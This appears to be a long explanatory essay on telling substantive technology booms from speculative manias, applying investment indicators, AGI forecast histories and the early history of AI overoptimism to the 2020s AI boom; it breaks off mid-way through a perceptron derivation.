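# How to tell a substantive technology boom from a speculative mania, and what the tests say about AI in the 2020s

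## The question and the five booms compared

A technology boom is a period when investment in a new technology and public attention to it rise quickly. Railways, electricity and the internet each had at least one, and artificial intelligence (AI) has been in one since about 2020. In some booms, investors put money into products that worked and that customers bought. In others, they bought mainly to resell later, and many markets had both kinds of investor at once.

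A substantive boom is a rapid rise in investment and attention with growing capability, use and revenue behind it, whether or not investors overpay. A speculative mania is a rise that rests mainly on the expectation of selling to later buyers at a higher price. The word bubble describes only prices. Assets are in a bubble when they cost more than their expected future cash flows can justify. The technology behind them may still be real, so a substantive boom can contain a bubble. People argue over whether a bubble exists for as long as it lasts because nobody can observe expected cash flows directly. It is easier to agree on fundamentals, which are the measurable facts about a technology and its business (capability, cost, use, revenue, profit), as opposed to prices and opinions.

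### Three claims about AI

Arguments over whether AI is "hype" usually treat three separate claims as one. The technology claim is that AI systems do useful things reliably enough for people to depend on them. The price claim is that AI companies' shares and data centres cost no more than their future earnings can justify. The AGI claim is that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, is near.

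Prominent people in the industry accept one of these claims and reject another. *Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop* (Smith, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thought investors were overexcited about AI but also thought AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. According to *AI's double bubble trouble* (Thornhill, 2025), OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, expected AI to transform the economy and also expected a lot of people to lose a lot of money. The scientist Stephen Wolfram told an audience in London that AI was obviously in a bubble. He also thought it could transform scientific discovery, and he dismissed talk of AGI as meaningless.

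The technology claim and the price claim come apart in both directions:

| | Prices justified | Prices not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Technology real | Internet shares near their low of October 2002 | The dot-com internet of 1999 and early 2000: real but overpriced |
| Technology not real | A long-shot research venture, cheap enough to match its odds | Theranos, a blood-testing firm that investors valued at about $9 billion in 2014 and whose device did not work as claimed |

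Both internet entries concern the same technology. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index heavy with technology companies, lost about 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, while the number of people online kept growing. The judgement that the shares were reasonably priced at the bottom relies on hindsight, and many companies still trading then failed later.

The AGI claim does not belong in the table, but it bears on the price claim. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told Thornhill, as a thought experiment, that a company that reached AGI and then went beyond it would probably be worth more than any other company in history. Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm's ordinary business is worth $200 billion and that reaching AGI would add $10 trillion. A 3% chance of reaching it adds $300 billion, so a fair price for the whole firm is $500 billion. If the chance is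 1%, the fair price drops to $300 billion. Anyone who defends a high price in this way has already assumed a view about AGI, and so cannot cite the price as evidence for that view. Even if AGI came early, today's shares might not be good value, since competition might pass most of the gains to customers or to companies that do not exist yet.

### The five episodes

**AI, about 1956 to 1974.** The field took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Within a few years researchers had written programs that proved theorems in logic and solved school algebra problems. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Governments, above all the US Department of Defense, paid for most of the research. Success on small, tidy problems did not carry over to large ones. In 1973 the mathematician James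 Lighthill, reviewing the field for Britain's Science Research Council, judged that it had fallen far short of its promises, and British and American funders cut back. There was hardly any market in AI shares, so the price claim barely applies to this episode, though sponsors could still overpay through grants.

**Expert systems, about 1980 to 1990.** An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. In 1980 the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation began using one, XCON, to work out which parts a customer's order needed. Other companies followed, hoping to copy scarce expertise cheaply, and in 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year programme to build "fifth generation" computers. Start-ups sold specialised machines for running AI software until that market collapsed in 1987. By about 1990 most corporate buyers had lost interest, partly because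 large rule sets were expensive to keep up to date. This is a mixed case because some of the systems had been worth what they cost.

**The dot-com boom, 1995 to 2002.** Promoters said that commerce and communication would move online, and that the companies that gathered an audience first would earn the profits later. Investors often valued these companies by website traffic instead of cash flow. Shares in TheGlobe.com, which two Cornell students had founded with $15,000, rose 606% on their first day of trading. Smith attributes the crash that began in March 2000 to three causes: the US Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from around 4.7% in early 1999 to 6.5% by May 2000, a downturn in Japan frightened investors, and most of the companies had business models that did not work. Telecom firms had also laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed. Much of what the promoters promised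 about the internet came true, but later than they had said, and often other shareholders benefited.

**Cryptocurrency, since about 2013.** Bitcoin, a digital currency that runs without a central bank, appeared in 2009 and first drew wide public attention in 2013, when its price passed $1,000. Its original promise was electronic cash that people could send each other without a bank. Promoters later called it "digital gold", a phrase that newmoney.gr's *Bitcoin* mentions in its account of the slump of November 2026. Bitcoin fell to about $55,130 in that slump, some 56% below its peak of roughly $126,000, and the total value of all cryptocurrencies fell to around half its high of $4.28 trillion. Even after most of that fall, Bitcoin's price was still about 7,900% higher than ten years before, according to Sözcü's *Bitcoin 60 bin doların altına geriledi* (2026). Bitcoin pays no interest or dividend,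 so a holder can profit only by selling to a later buyer at a higher price. This closely fits the definition of a mania, although supporters answer that gold pays no dividend either.

**AI since 2020.** The current boom is based on large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, which can write, answer questions and produce computer code. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The promises range from a helpful office tool to the automation of most cognitive work. Corporate investment in AI worldwide grew thirteenfold in ten years to reach $252.3 billion in 2024, according to a Stanford University figure cited by Smith. The outcome is not yet known. AI shares fell steeply in November 2026 and had recovered part of the loss by 1 December, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade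 steadies* (2026).

### How AGI timelines moved after 2020

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, best given as a probability distribution. Most reports give only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. Forecasters also disagree about what counts as AGI.

Metaculus is a website that pools its users' predictions and scores their accuracy. Its main AGI question has four conditions, one of them a test of robotic skill. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, tracks the answers over time. The research group AI Impacts, where Katja Grace leads the work, surveys published AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site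 Portfolio, gives the medians from four rounds of that survey.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) provides a third set of figures. The institute asked its panel about a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

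| Forecasters | When they answered | Median year | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | 2020 | about 2070 | 80,000 Hours |
| Metaculus users | early 2025 | 2031 | 80,000 Hours |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| Published AI researchers | 2016 | 2061 | Portfolio |
| Published AI researchers | 2022 | 2059 | Portfolio |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 | Portfolio |
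| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | 2042 | Portfolio |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | 2050, if AGI comes before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |

Nearly all of the change in the researchers' answers came after 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which covers a separate 2019 survey, found no significant change from 2016, and the people who answered both times had moved their date later, from 2062 to 2076. In the 2022 survey the median researcher expected to wait 37 years. The wait fell to 24 years in the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT came out, and to 18 by the end of 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, covers the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers and gives the shift from the year before as 13 years, which would put the 2022 median at 2060 instead of 2059.

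The wording of the question can matter more than any of these shifts. In the December 2024 round, the researchers' median for the automation of every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than their median for machines that do every task better and more cheaply. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the gap is hard to justify, and Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why it is so large. Looser definitions produce earlier dates. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about systems that do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, and 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Metaculus also asks about an easier milestone, "weak" AGI. Its users at one time expected it in January 2026, about 25 years sooner than they had expected in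 early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

The panel's 2050 date is conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median date if that happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or 40%. The panel put three-quarters of the conditional probability before 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. These estimates are rough, because medians from different questions do not strictly multiply, but they are still far later than Metaculus's 2033.

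Timelines have sometimes lengthened too. The Metaculus median date was two years later in February 2026 than in early 2025. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows named individuals who have each made at least two forecasts, so a change in who answered cannot explain the shifts. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their dates earlier. In 2025, several moved them later, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. Between January and April 2026, everyone in the collection who revised a forecast, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, moved it earlier. The comparison is loose, because its author had to match differing definitions and guess at some of the ranges.

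### Measured progress or excitement

These revisions could reflect measured progress in AI or excitement about it. Some of them seem to correct a specific error. Researchers in the 2022 survey thought AI would not write simple Python code until around 2027, but 80,000 Hours judges that AI systems could do so by 2024 at the latest, perhaps by 2023. People whose forecast for a checkable milestone was several years too late have good reason to bring other dates forward, though the error doesn't show by how much.

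Several forecasters moved their dates further away in 2025, which is also weak evidence that excitement alone doesn't explain the forecasts. Investment was at a record that year, and by October the Bank of England and the IMF were among those warning about share valuations, as Thornhill notes. If forecasters had simply been following the mood of the market, their dates should have moved closer.

The record also gives reasons to doubt the forecasts. Forecasters who have used all the evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. But the dates have moved the same way in survey after survey, which suggests that the earlier ones lagged behind what people could have known. Many individuals also changed direction together in early 2026, perhaps in response to the same new results or to each other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*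 (2026) warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can do. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies now publish less, so fewer of them are invited. This probably biases the surveys in the opposite direction.

The forecasters' short-range record is better than these doubts might suggest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared predictions made about a year ahead with the 2025 results, and found the median forecast mostly on target for benchmarks (standard tests) of AI research and development. But 80,000 Hours cautions that skill at predicting near-term events may not extend to distant and radically new ones, and a good record on next year's test scores doesn't settle whether 2033, 2042 or 2050 is the better date for AGI.

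## Choosing indicators that can tell a substantive boom from a mania

An indicator is useful only if it would probably differ between a substantive boom and a mania. Share prices and press coverage rise in every technology boom. In 1999 they rose for internet companies that became large businesses and for others that closed within two years, so neither could help an investor tell them apart. It is best to decide what to expect from an indicator in each case before looking at the data, because afterwards people can interpret almost any figure as support for the view they already held.

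### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, puts a number on how much an indicator helps. Its simplest form uses odds:

> odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the boom is substantive, divided by its probability if the boom is a mania. If the ratio is 1, the observation doesn't change the odds that the boom is substantive.

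In an example with invented figures, an analyst starts with even odds, or a 50% chance, that a boom is substantive. She learns that share prices have doubled and that newspapers cover the sector daily. If this happens in 90% of substantive booms and 95% of manias, the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, and her estimate falls only to 49%. She then learns that most customers renewed at full price after a year, and that no supplier or investor had paid them to buy. If this happens in 80% of substantive booms and 20% of manias, the ratio is 4, and her odds rise to 3.8 to 1, a 79% chance. If most customers had left, the ratio would have been 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25, and her estimate would have fallen to 19%.

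The second ratio is far from 1 because customers in a mania often buy with investors' money or below cost, and stop buying when the money runs out. The analyst can multiply the two ratios only if the observations are roughly independent, and a hundred articles about the same rise in share prices count as about one observation.

The starting odds matter too. If the analyst had begun at 1 to 3, the renewals alone would have brought her to only 57%. Past cases can supply a starting point. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a study of 51 innovations of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, 37 of which (73%, or odds of about 2.6 to 1) led to bubbles. But this is a base rate for overpricing, and many of those technologies worked.

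An indicator can therefore be informative about one claim and nearly useless for another. Exponential View (2025), the newsletter of the technology analyst Azeem Azhar, gives the example of Amazon, whose revenue grew from $2.76 billion in 2000 to $3.12 billion in 2001 while investors' expectations collapsed. The growing sales were good evidence that people wanted online shopping, but poor evidence that Amazon's shares had been worth their price.

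### Which part of the industry to judge

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, argue against judging all of AI as a whole. They divide the industry into seven segments because each earns money differently and could be overpriced on its own. The table condenses their analysis into four layers.

| Layer | What supports its prices | How a bubble could form | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
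| Chips | Large sales, high margins, scarce supply | Investors assume that shortages will last; customers order twice | Quality of the order backlog, dependence on a few customers |
| Cloud platforms and data centres | Established business customers, strong balance sheets | Companies overbuild to protect their position; loans outlast the chips | Share of capacity in use, return on invested capital |
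| Model developers | Fast adoption | Computing costs stay high while rival models get cheaper | Margin after computing costs, customer retention, sales to related companies |
| Applications | Automation of particular jobs | Customers can switch easily to a similar product | Revenue from last year's customers a year later |

Strong demand at one layer of the industry is not necessarily evidence of strong demand at the next. Wang and Chen cite the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue of $81.6 billion in a single quarter as a prominent example of real demand. That revenue shows that Nvidia's customers are spending, but the largest of them are building data centres, and Nvidia's sales would be just as high, for a while, if they were building too many. Makers of network equipment had record sales in the late 1990s while telecom firms were laying fibre that nobody needed. Chip sales therefore have a likelihood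 ratio not far from 1 as evidence that the final users of AI will pay enough. Renewals by the businesses and consumers who use the applications are more informative.

The framework has five parts. An analyst first works out how far each company depends on AI, since many only mention it in their marketing. She then estimates what the company is worth from its expected cash flows, tests whether its share price has grown explosively, measures hype and the issue of new shares, and checks whether capital spending can pay for itself. Wang and Chen call the gap between price and estimated worth "residual exuberance", defined as the natural logarithm of the price minus that of the estimate. For a share priced at $150 that the analyst values at $100, it is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41. If she raises her estimate to $150 to allow for products that do not exist yet, residual exuberance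 falls to zero.

This is a version of the economist Eugene Fama's point that any test of whether a price is wrong also tests the model that supplies the right price. Wang and Chen's answer is to value each company under several scenarios and look for agreement among different kinds of evidence. In their treatment of hype, the amount of press coverage means little by itself, but it becomes informative if it grows faster than revenue or predicts a company's fundraising better than it predicts sales.

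Finally, the analyst places each segment in one of four classes: buildout, boom, bubble risk or fragile bubble. The paper defines these classes in words, without numerical boundaries, so two careful analysts could classify the same segment differently. The paper is a research design and contains no new estimates. Its conclusion that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some places is a judgement based on other people's evidence.

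### Azhar's five gauges

Azhar has gone further in setting thresholds. His dashboard, which Exponential View introduced in September 2025, has five gauges that each read green, amber or red.

| Gauge | How to compute it | Published warning line | Earlier booms | AI in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic strain | Investment in the technology as a share of GDP | Amber above 1%, red above 2% | US railways about 4% in 1872; telecoms about 1% | 0.9%, green |
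| Industry strain | A year's capital spending divided by a year's revenue | No figure for red | Railways about 2; telecoms just under 4 | About 6, amber |
| Revenue momentum | Years until revenue doubles at its current growth rate | No figure for red | Railways 3.5 years; telecoms 4.7 years | About 1 year, green |
| Valuation heat | Share price divided by yearly earnings per share | "Frothy" at 50 to 60 | Railways about 20; Nasdaq about 72 at the dot-com peak | About 32, green |
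| Funding quality | A judgement about who supplies the money and on what terms | Unstable if companies' own cash covers under 25% of capital spending | Railway debt averaged 46% of assets | "Greenish" |

Revenue growing at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years. Railway revenue was growing by 22% a year before the crash of 1873, fast enough to double in 3.5 years, and telecom revenue was growing by 16% a year, fast enough to double in 4.7 years.

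No single gauge would have caught every crash. Railway shares were cheap relative to earnings before 1873, and telecom investment was only about 1% of GDP before 2001. This is a good reason to use several gauges, but the verdict then depends heavily on how many red gauges Azhar requires, and that number has changed. In the original essay, two reds meant a bubble. *AI isn't a bubble—but it's showing warning signs* (Nolan, 2025) reports that by November 2025 two meant caution and three meant a bubble. Azhar later wrote in *Why $650 billion in AI investment is not a bubble* that every historical bubble he had studied had at least three.

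The original essay does not support that last claim. It named two red gauges for the telecom crash (revenue growth and funding quality) and two for the dot-com crash (industry strain and valuations). Under the stricter rule, the dashboard would have signaled only caution before both. Azhar may have had good reasons to rescore those cases, but a threshold changed after the first readings gives less protection against wishful thinking.

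The colour of the industry-strain gauge also changed, from amber in September to red in November, although capital spending was about six times revenue in both months. Nolan reports that this was partly because the method changed from using forecast revenue to using actual revenue from the past twelve months.

The article on the $650 billion gives a later reading, with two gauges amber and none red. The article is undated, but a newsletter piece with the same figures, *Everyone’s looking for a bubble. No one sees the stampede*, came out five months after the original essay, so the reading is from about February 2026. Industry strain had fallen from 6.1 to 4.7, which was still above the telecom peak but no longer red. Azhar expected the ratio to drop below 3 by the second quarter of 2026.

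His own later figures make that unlikely. In *Full Transcript*, an interview by excessreturnspod from the summer of 2026, he put spending on generative AI outside China at $110 billion for the year to June. The ratio would be below 3 only if a year's capital spending were under $330 billion, and it had already been heading for about $370 billion in 2025. Dividing the $650 billion in his title by June's revenue, scaled up to a full year ($175 billion), gives a ratio of about 3.7. He probably counted revenue differently in the interview. He had earlier reported $13.8 billion for December 2025, or $166 billion a year, which would leave hardly any growth by June, yet he told the interviewer that growth was about as fast as in December.

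The measure of economic strain depends on the choice of denominator. TensorFeed, a website that collects such estimates, puts AI spending at about 0.8% of world GDP, which is green. It puts the large US cloud companies' spending at about 2% of US GDP (which it estimates at about $31.8 trillion), on the edge of red. In September 2025 Azhar counted only the spending that would take place in the United States, perhaps 70% of the total. If the same share of $650 billion is spent there, the result is 1.4% of US GDP, which is amber.

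A threshold that can be failed has to specify the layer, the accounting basis, the denominator and the date, as well as a number. Exponential View's test is whether revenue per dollar of capital spending rises to between 0.5 and 1.0, which would be demanding if it had a deadline. Azhar does at least name developments that would change his mind, such as industry strain rising back towards 6 or chips losing their value before they earn back their cost. He also concedes that AI could turn out to be a bubble that pays off over twenty years, as the internet did.

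### Comparing booms that burst with those that did not

A red gauge on the dashboard is a warning only if gauges turn red more often in booms that crash than in booms that end well. Estimating that likelihood ratio requires data on both kinds of boom, but Azhar takes his main comparisons from railways, telecoms and the dot-com years, all of which ended in a crash. He briefly mentions one success, Microsoft's cloud business Azure, where capital spending was 70% to 90% of revenue from 2015 to 2018. The figure for AI is several times higher, but one success is too few to show what is normal in booms that end well.

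*Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), by Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch of the University of Maryland, examines 58 innovations, including electric lighting, aviation and the internet, and asks why some led to bubbles while others did not. The laser became a major business without one. Goldfarb and Kirsch found four factors that make a bubble more likely.

The first factor is uncertainty, especially about how anyone will make money from the technology. When commercial radio began in the early 1920s, it was clear that broadcasting worked but not who would pay for it. The second is the presence of pure-play companies, whose fortunes depend mostly on the new technology, so investors can bet on it directly. The third is novice investors, who have little experience of judging such bets. The fourth is a narrative about the future that is simple and exciting enough to get many people to buy at the same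 time. These factors reinforce one another, because uncertainty makes it hard to prove an optimistic story wrong and pure-play shares give newcomers an easy way to act on it.

AI has plenty of uncertainty and many stories. The other two factors, novice investors and pure plays, were weaker until recently, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private and most people could invest in them only indirectly, for example through Microsoft or Amazon. That began to change in 2026. *Updating our AI Bubble Call* by econjared, economist Jared Bernstein's newsletter, describes SpaceX's record share offering, which by then included xAI, and the plans of OpenAI and Anthropic to follow. These offerings strengthen both factors, but they also force companies to publish their losses and let pessimists bet against the shares, which should reduce uncertainty. There have been only about half as many offerings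 as in 1995 to 2000, though they are about twice as large on average, so the public is less likely to be offered shares in many tiny companies with no serious business.

On balance, the four factors support Bernstein's view that AI shares are more likely than not in a bubble. A high score on whether the technology is real is about as likely in a mania as in a substantive boom (a likelihood ratio near 1), because working technologies such as aviation had bubbles too.

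### Few cases and convenient analogies

Even 58 cases are not many, because four factors that can each be present or absent make 16 combinations, which leaves fewer than four innovations per combination on average. Several of the cases also shared a stock market, so they are not independent. Radio and aviation shares, for example, both soared in the late 1920s. Researchers who score an old technology for "uncertainty" or "narrative" also usually know how it turned out, which can bias the score.

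With three cases the problem is much worse. A gauge that turns red before only 37% of crashes would still turn red before all three of Azhar's crashes about one time in twenty, since 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05. With five gauges, three colours and adjustable thresholds, it is also easy to find a rule that fits three past crashes perfectly, even if it cannot predict future ones. A fairer test would set the thresholds on two of the crashes, check them on the third, and then see how often they give a false alarm in booms that did not crash.

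With so few cases, it is easy to choose the analogy that suits the conclusion. In Wang and Chen's list of candidates, telecoms and the dot-com years suggest that investors are putting too much money into AI, while electricity and cloud computing suggest that large early spending can pay off after a delay. Someone who expects a crash can point out that AI's capital spending is higher relative to revenue than it was in telecoms, and a skeptic can reply that AI revenue is growing several times faster than railway revenue was in 1873. Both comparisons are accurate, but neither allows for the fact that railway track lasts for decades, while an advanced AI chip is at its most useful for perhaps three years.

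The best way to avoid biased comparisons is to choose them for each layer of the industry before looking at the figures, and to include successes. For data centres, the obvious comparisons are railways, telecom networks, electricity grids and the cloud build-out of the 2010s. For AI applications, they are the internet retailers and software companies of the late 1990s, including both survivors and failures.

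## Do early successes scale? The warning signs of the 1960s

Nearly all the AI programs that became famous in the 1950s and 1960s ran in toy domains, which are small, fully specified problem worlds where a program can succeed without the knowledge or search that real problems need. It was reasonable to begin with small problems, as researchers in every field do, but the forecasters went wrong by judging how hard large problems would be from their success on small ones. Some of their contemporaries pointed this out.

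### The programs and their worlds

One of the first systems to reach the front pages translated Russian into English. Leon Dostert of Georgetown University developed it with IBM and showed it to reporters in New York on 7 January 1954. According to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, it had six grammar rules and 250 vocabulary items, counting word stems and endings separately. Dostert's team chose the sentences, a little over sixty in all. Most were short statements about organic chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes."

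The newspapers did report how small the system was. *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954), on the front page of the New York Times, put its vocabulary at 250 words but added that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number the machine could store. Storage turned out not to be the main difficulty. Dostert himself forecast that machines might be translating in important fields "five, perhaps three, years hence".

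| Program | What it did | Its world | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Theorist (Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, 1956) | Proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica* | Elementary logic with five axioms | The axioms and rules of thumb for choosing steps |
| General Problem Solver (the same team, from 1957) | Solved puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi | A few objects and legal moves | A description of each puzzle, and which moves reduce which differences |
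| Checkers program (Arthur Samuel, 1950s and 1960s) | Beat a strong amateur in 1962 | 32 playable squares and fixed rules | The features of a position that matter |
| SHRDLU (Terry Winograd, about 1970) | Obeyed typed English commands and answered questions | A simulated table top with coloured blocks | Grammar, word meanings and facts about blocks |

The General Problem Solver compared the current state of a puzzle with the goal and picked a move that would reduce the difference. If something blocked that move, it first solved the smaller problem of removing the obstacle. The procedure was general, but a person had to prepare each new puzzle for it by hand.

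Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position by adding up features such as the number of pieces, each multiplied by a weight. It learned part of its skill by adjusting those weights as it played against itself. It beat Robert Nealey, an amateur who was not a champion, but in 1966 it lost all eight of its games against the two players who were then contesting the world title.

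### What the researchers forecast

In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), Muehlhauser traced many of the best-known predictions to their original sources. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know whether excessive optimism in past forecasts should make it doubt new ones.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, in a 1957 talk published in 1958: within ten years a computer will "be the world's chess champion" | Came true in 1997, about 30 years late |
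| Simon, 1960, reprinted in 1965: in twenty years' time, machines will have the ability to do "any work" a person can | Did not come true by 1985 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967: within a generation, "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" | Did not come true by the 1990s |
| *Life* magazine, 1970, quoting Minsky: in three to eight years, "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" | Did not come true by 1978, and Minsky denied having said it |

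Two of these are weaker evidence than they look. Simon's sentence about "any work" comes from a passage on the division of labour, in which he expected people to keep an advantage in some manual jobs, face-to-face services and some kinds of problem solving, so he may not have meant that machines would match people at everything. The *Life* article is unreliable. Minsky later said that Brad Darrach, who wrote it, had made up the quotation. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot was fit to explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

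The remaining forecasts were still very optimistic. In the 1957 talk, Simon also expected that "in a visible future" machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

The other experts were more divided. In 1972 Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to the field. 27% expected computers to show intelligence at an adult human level within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years (figures are rounded). Nearly three-quarters thought it would take until after 1992. Several critics had published their attacks by 1972, so a survey in 1962 might have found more optimists.

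Some prominent scientists had never shared the optimism. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. He wrote in 1963 that the question of what to do if machines became smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. At a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy, a founder of AI, told John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, that Pierce's picture of computers was static and out of date. Pierce, who had said he was no expert on computers, replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered to bet on what a computer would eventually read, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

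Most early AI papers did not forecast any dates, and Muehlhauser suspects that pessimists had less reason to write down their forecasts. He guesses that if he had studied the subject for under 15 hours at the time, mostly by talking to optimists, he might well have believed them. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce's views. Muehlhauser is guessing with hindsight, though Shannon and Pierce both saw the difficulties at the time.

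### Combinatorial explosion

If a program has ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible paths five steps long and 10^20 paths twenty steps long. In general, n options at each of r steps give n^r paths, and this rapid growth as r increases is called combinatorial explosion. A computer that checks a million paths a second would get through all the five-step paths in a tenth of a second, but would need about three million years for the twenty-step paths.

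Faster machines extend a search surprisingly little. Muehlhauser mentions that a 2015 Samsung smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster at arithmetic than the IBM 704, a leading computer of the 1950s. If a program has ten options at each step, every further step multiplies the work by ten, so a speed-up of that size lets it search only six more steps in the same time.

The alternative is to consider fewer options. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing which options to ignore, at the risk of missing the best one. If a heuristic cuts ten options to three at each step, a twenty-step search has about 3.5 billion paths, and the same computer finishes in an hour. If it cuts ten to nine, the search still takes around 385,000 years. On a five-step problem, both searches finish in under a tenth of a second. A demonstration on a small problem therefore cannot show whether a heuristic is good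 enough for a large one.

McCarthy wrote in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the field had recognised this problem from the beginning, though some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving. The heuristics that worked best usually came from human experience of one kind of problem. A rule for choosing chess moves does not help a program prove theorems, so success in one domain did not transfer easily to another.

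### The box in the pen

Language has a second difficulty. In 1951, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel became the first person to hold a research post in machine translation, and he later became the field's best-known critic. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he imagined a story in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen."

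"Pen" can mean a writing instrument or a small enclosure where a child plays. A dictionary lists both meanings, and the sentence is grammatical with either. English readers choose the enclosure because they know roughly how large toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are. A translation program has to choose too, because most languages have different words for the two meanings.

A programmer could fix this sentence by adding a rule that "pen" means an enclosure whenever a box is inside it, but would need another rule for every pair of objects that might turn up. Bar-Hillel concluded that the program would need an encyclopaedia of ordinary facts as well as a dictionary, and thought it absurd to expect anyone to provide such an encyclopaedia. The Georgetown researchers could avoid most such cases because they used only 250 vocabulary items and chose the sentences themselves.

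Missing knowledge also makes the combinatorial explosion worse. If fifteen words in a sentence each have two meanings, the sentence has 2^15, or 32,768, possible readings. People rule out nearly all of them immediately because they know what is plausible, and a program without that knowledge has no good way to do so.

Bar-Hillel objected only to full automation. The appendix belongs to a longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, in which he argued that high-quality, partly mechanised translation was attainable in the near future. Some others in the field soon shared his doubts. In 1962 he counted himself in a "small but apparently growing minority" who thought the work had reached an impasse despite better hardware. Anthony Oettinger, who worked on Russian translation at Harvard, accepted the main outlines of the critique and blamed "over-zealous propagandists"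 for the inflated hopes (Oettinger, 1963).

### Four critiques, 1965 to 1973

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the whole field of AI in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a paper he wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1965. He found that early successes in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had each raised hopes, but progress slowed when researchers tried harder cases. Researchers had treated these successes as first steps towards their larger goal, but the successes had not brought them closer to it.

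Dreyfus explained the pattern by contrasting the programs with how people think. A good chess player notices that one part of the board looks promising before working through any moves, and a listener usually settles on the right meaning of a word without trying the others. Programs that went through explicit lists of options had no equivalent ability. Muehlhauser had expected Dreyfus's paper to be weak, but judged it largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers mostly ignored or misrepresented it.

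Dreyfus made that easier by writing carelessly. He often claimed that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer running the programs of the time. He had also emphasized how badly chess programs played, and in 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him. The game showed that chess programs were improving, but it did not refute his argument about how people avoid most of the search.

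In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, known as ALPAC and chaired by Pierce, reviewed the translation research that government agencies were paying for. It found that no one had yet produced a machine translation of general scientific text, and that there was no immediate prospect of one. Human translators were faster and more accurate, and cost about half as much. The committee also found the sentences from the 1954 demonstration easier to read than recent machine output. The later programs had a harder task, because they had to translate ordinary scientific prose that their builders had not selected. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the government then cancelled all its funding for machine translation.

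The third critique was mathematical. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned from examples. In its simplest form it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. In their 1969 book "Perceptrons", Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that no choice of weights lets such a perceptron solve certain tasks.

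The smallest example has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and asks the perceptron to switch on when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The requirements are:

> - both inputs 0, output off: 0 ≤ t
> - only the first input 1, output on: a > t
> - only the second input 1, output on: b > t
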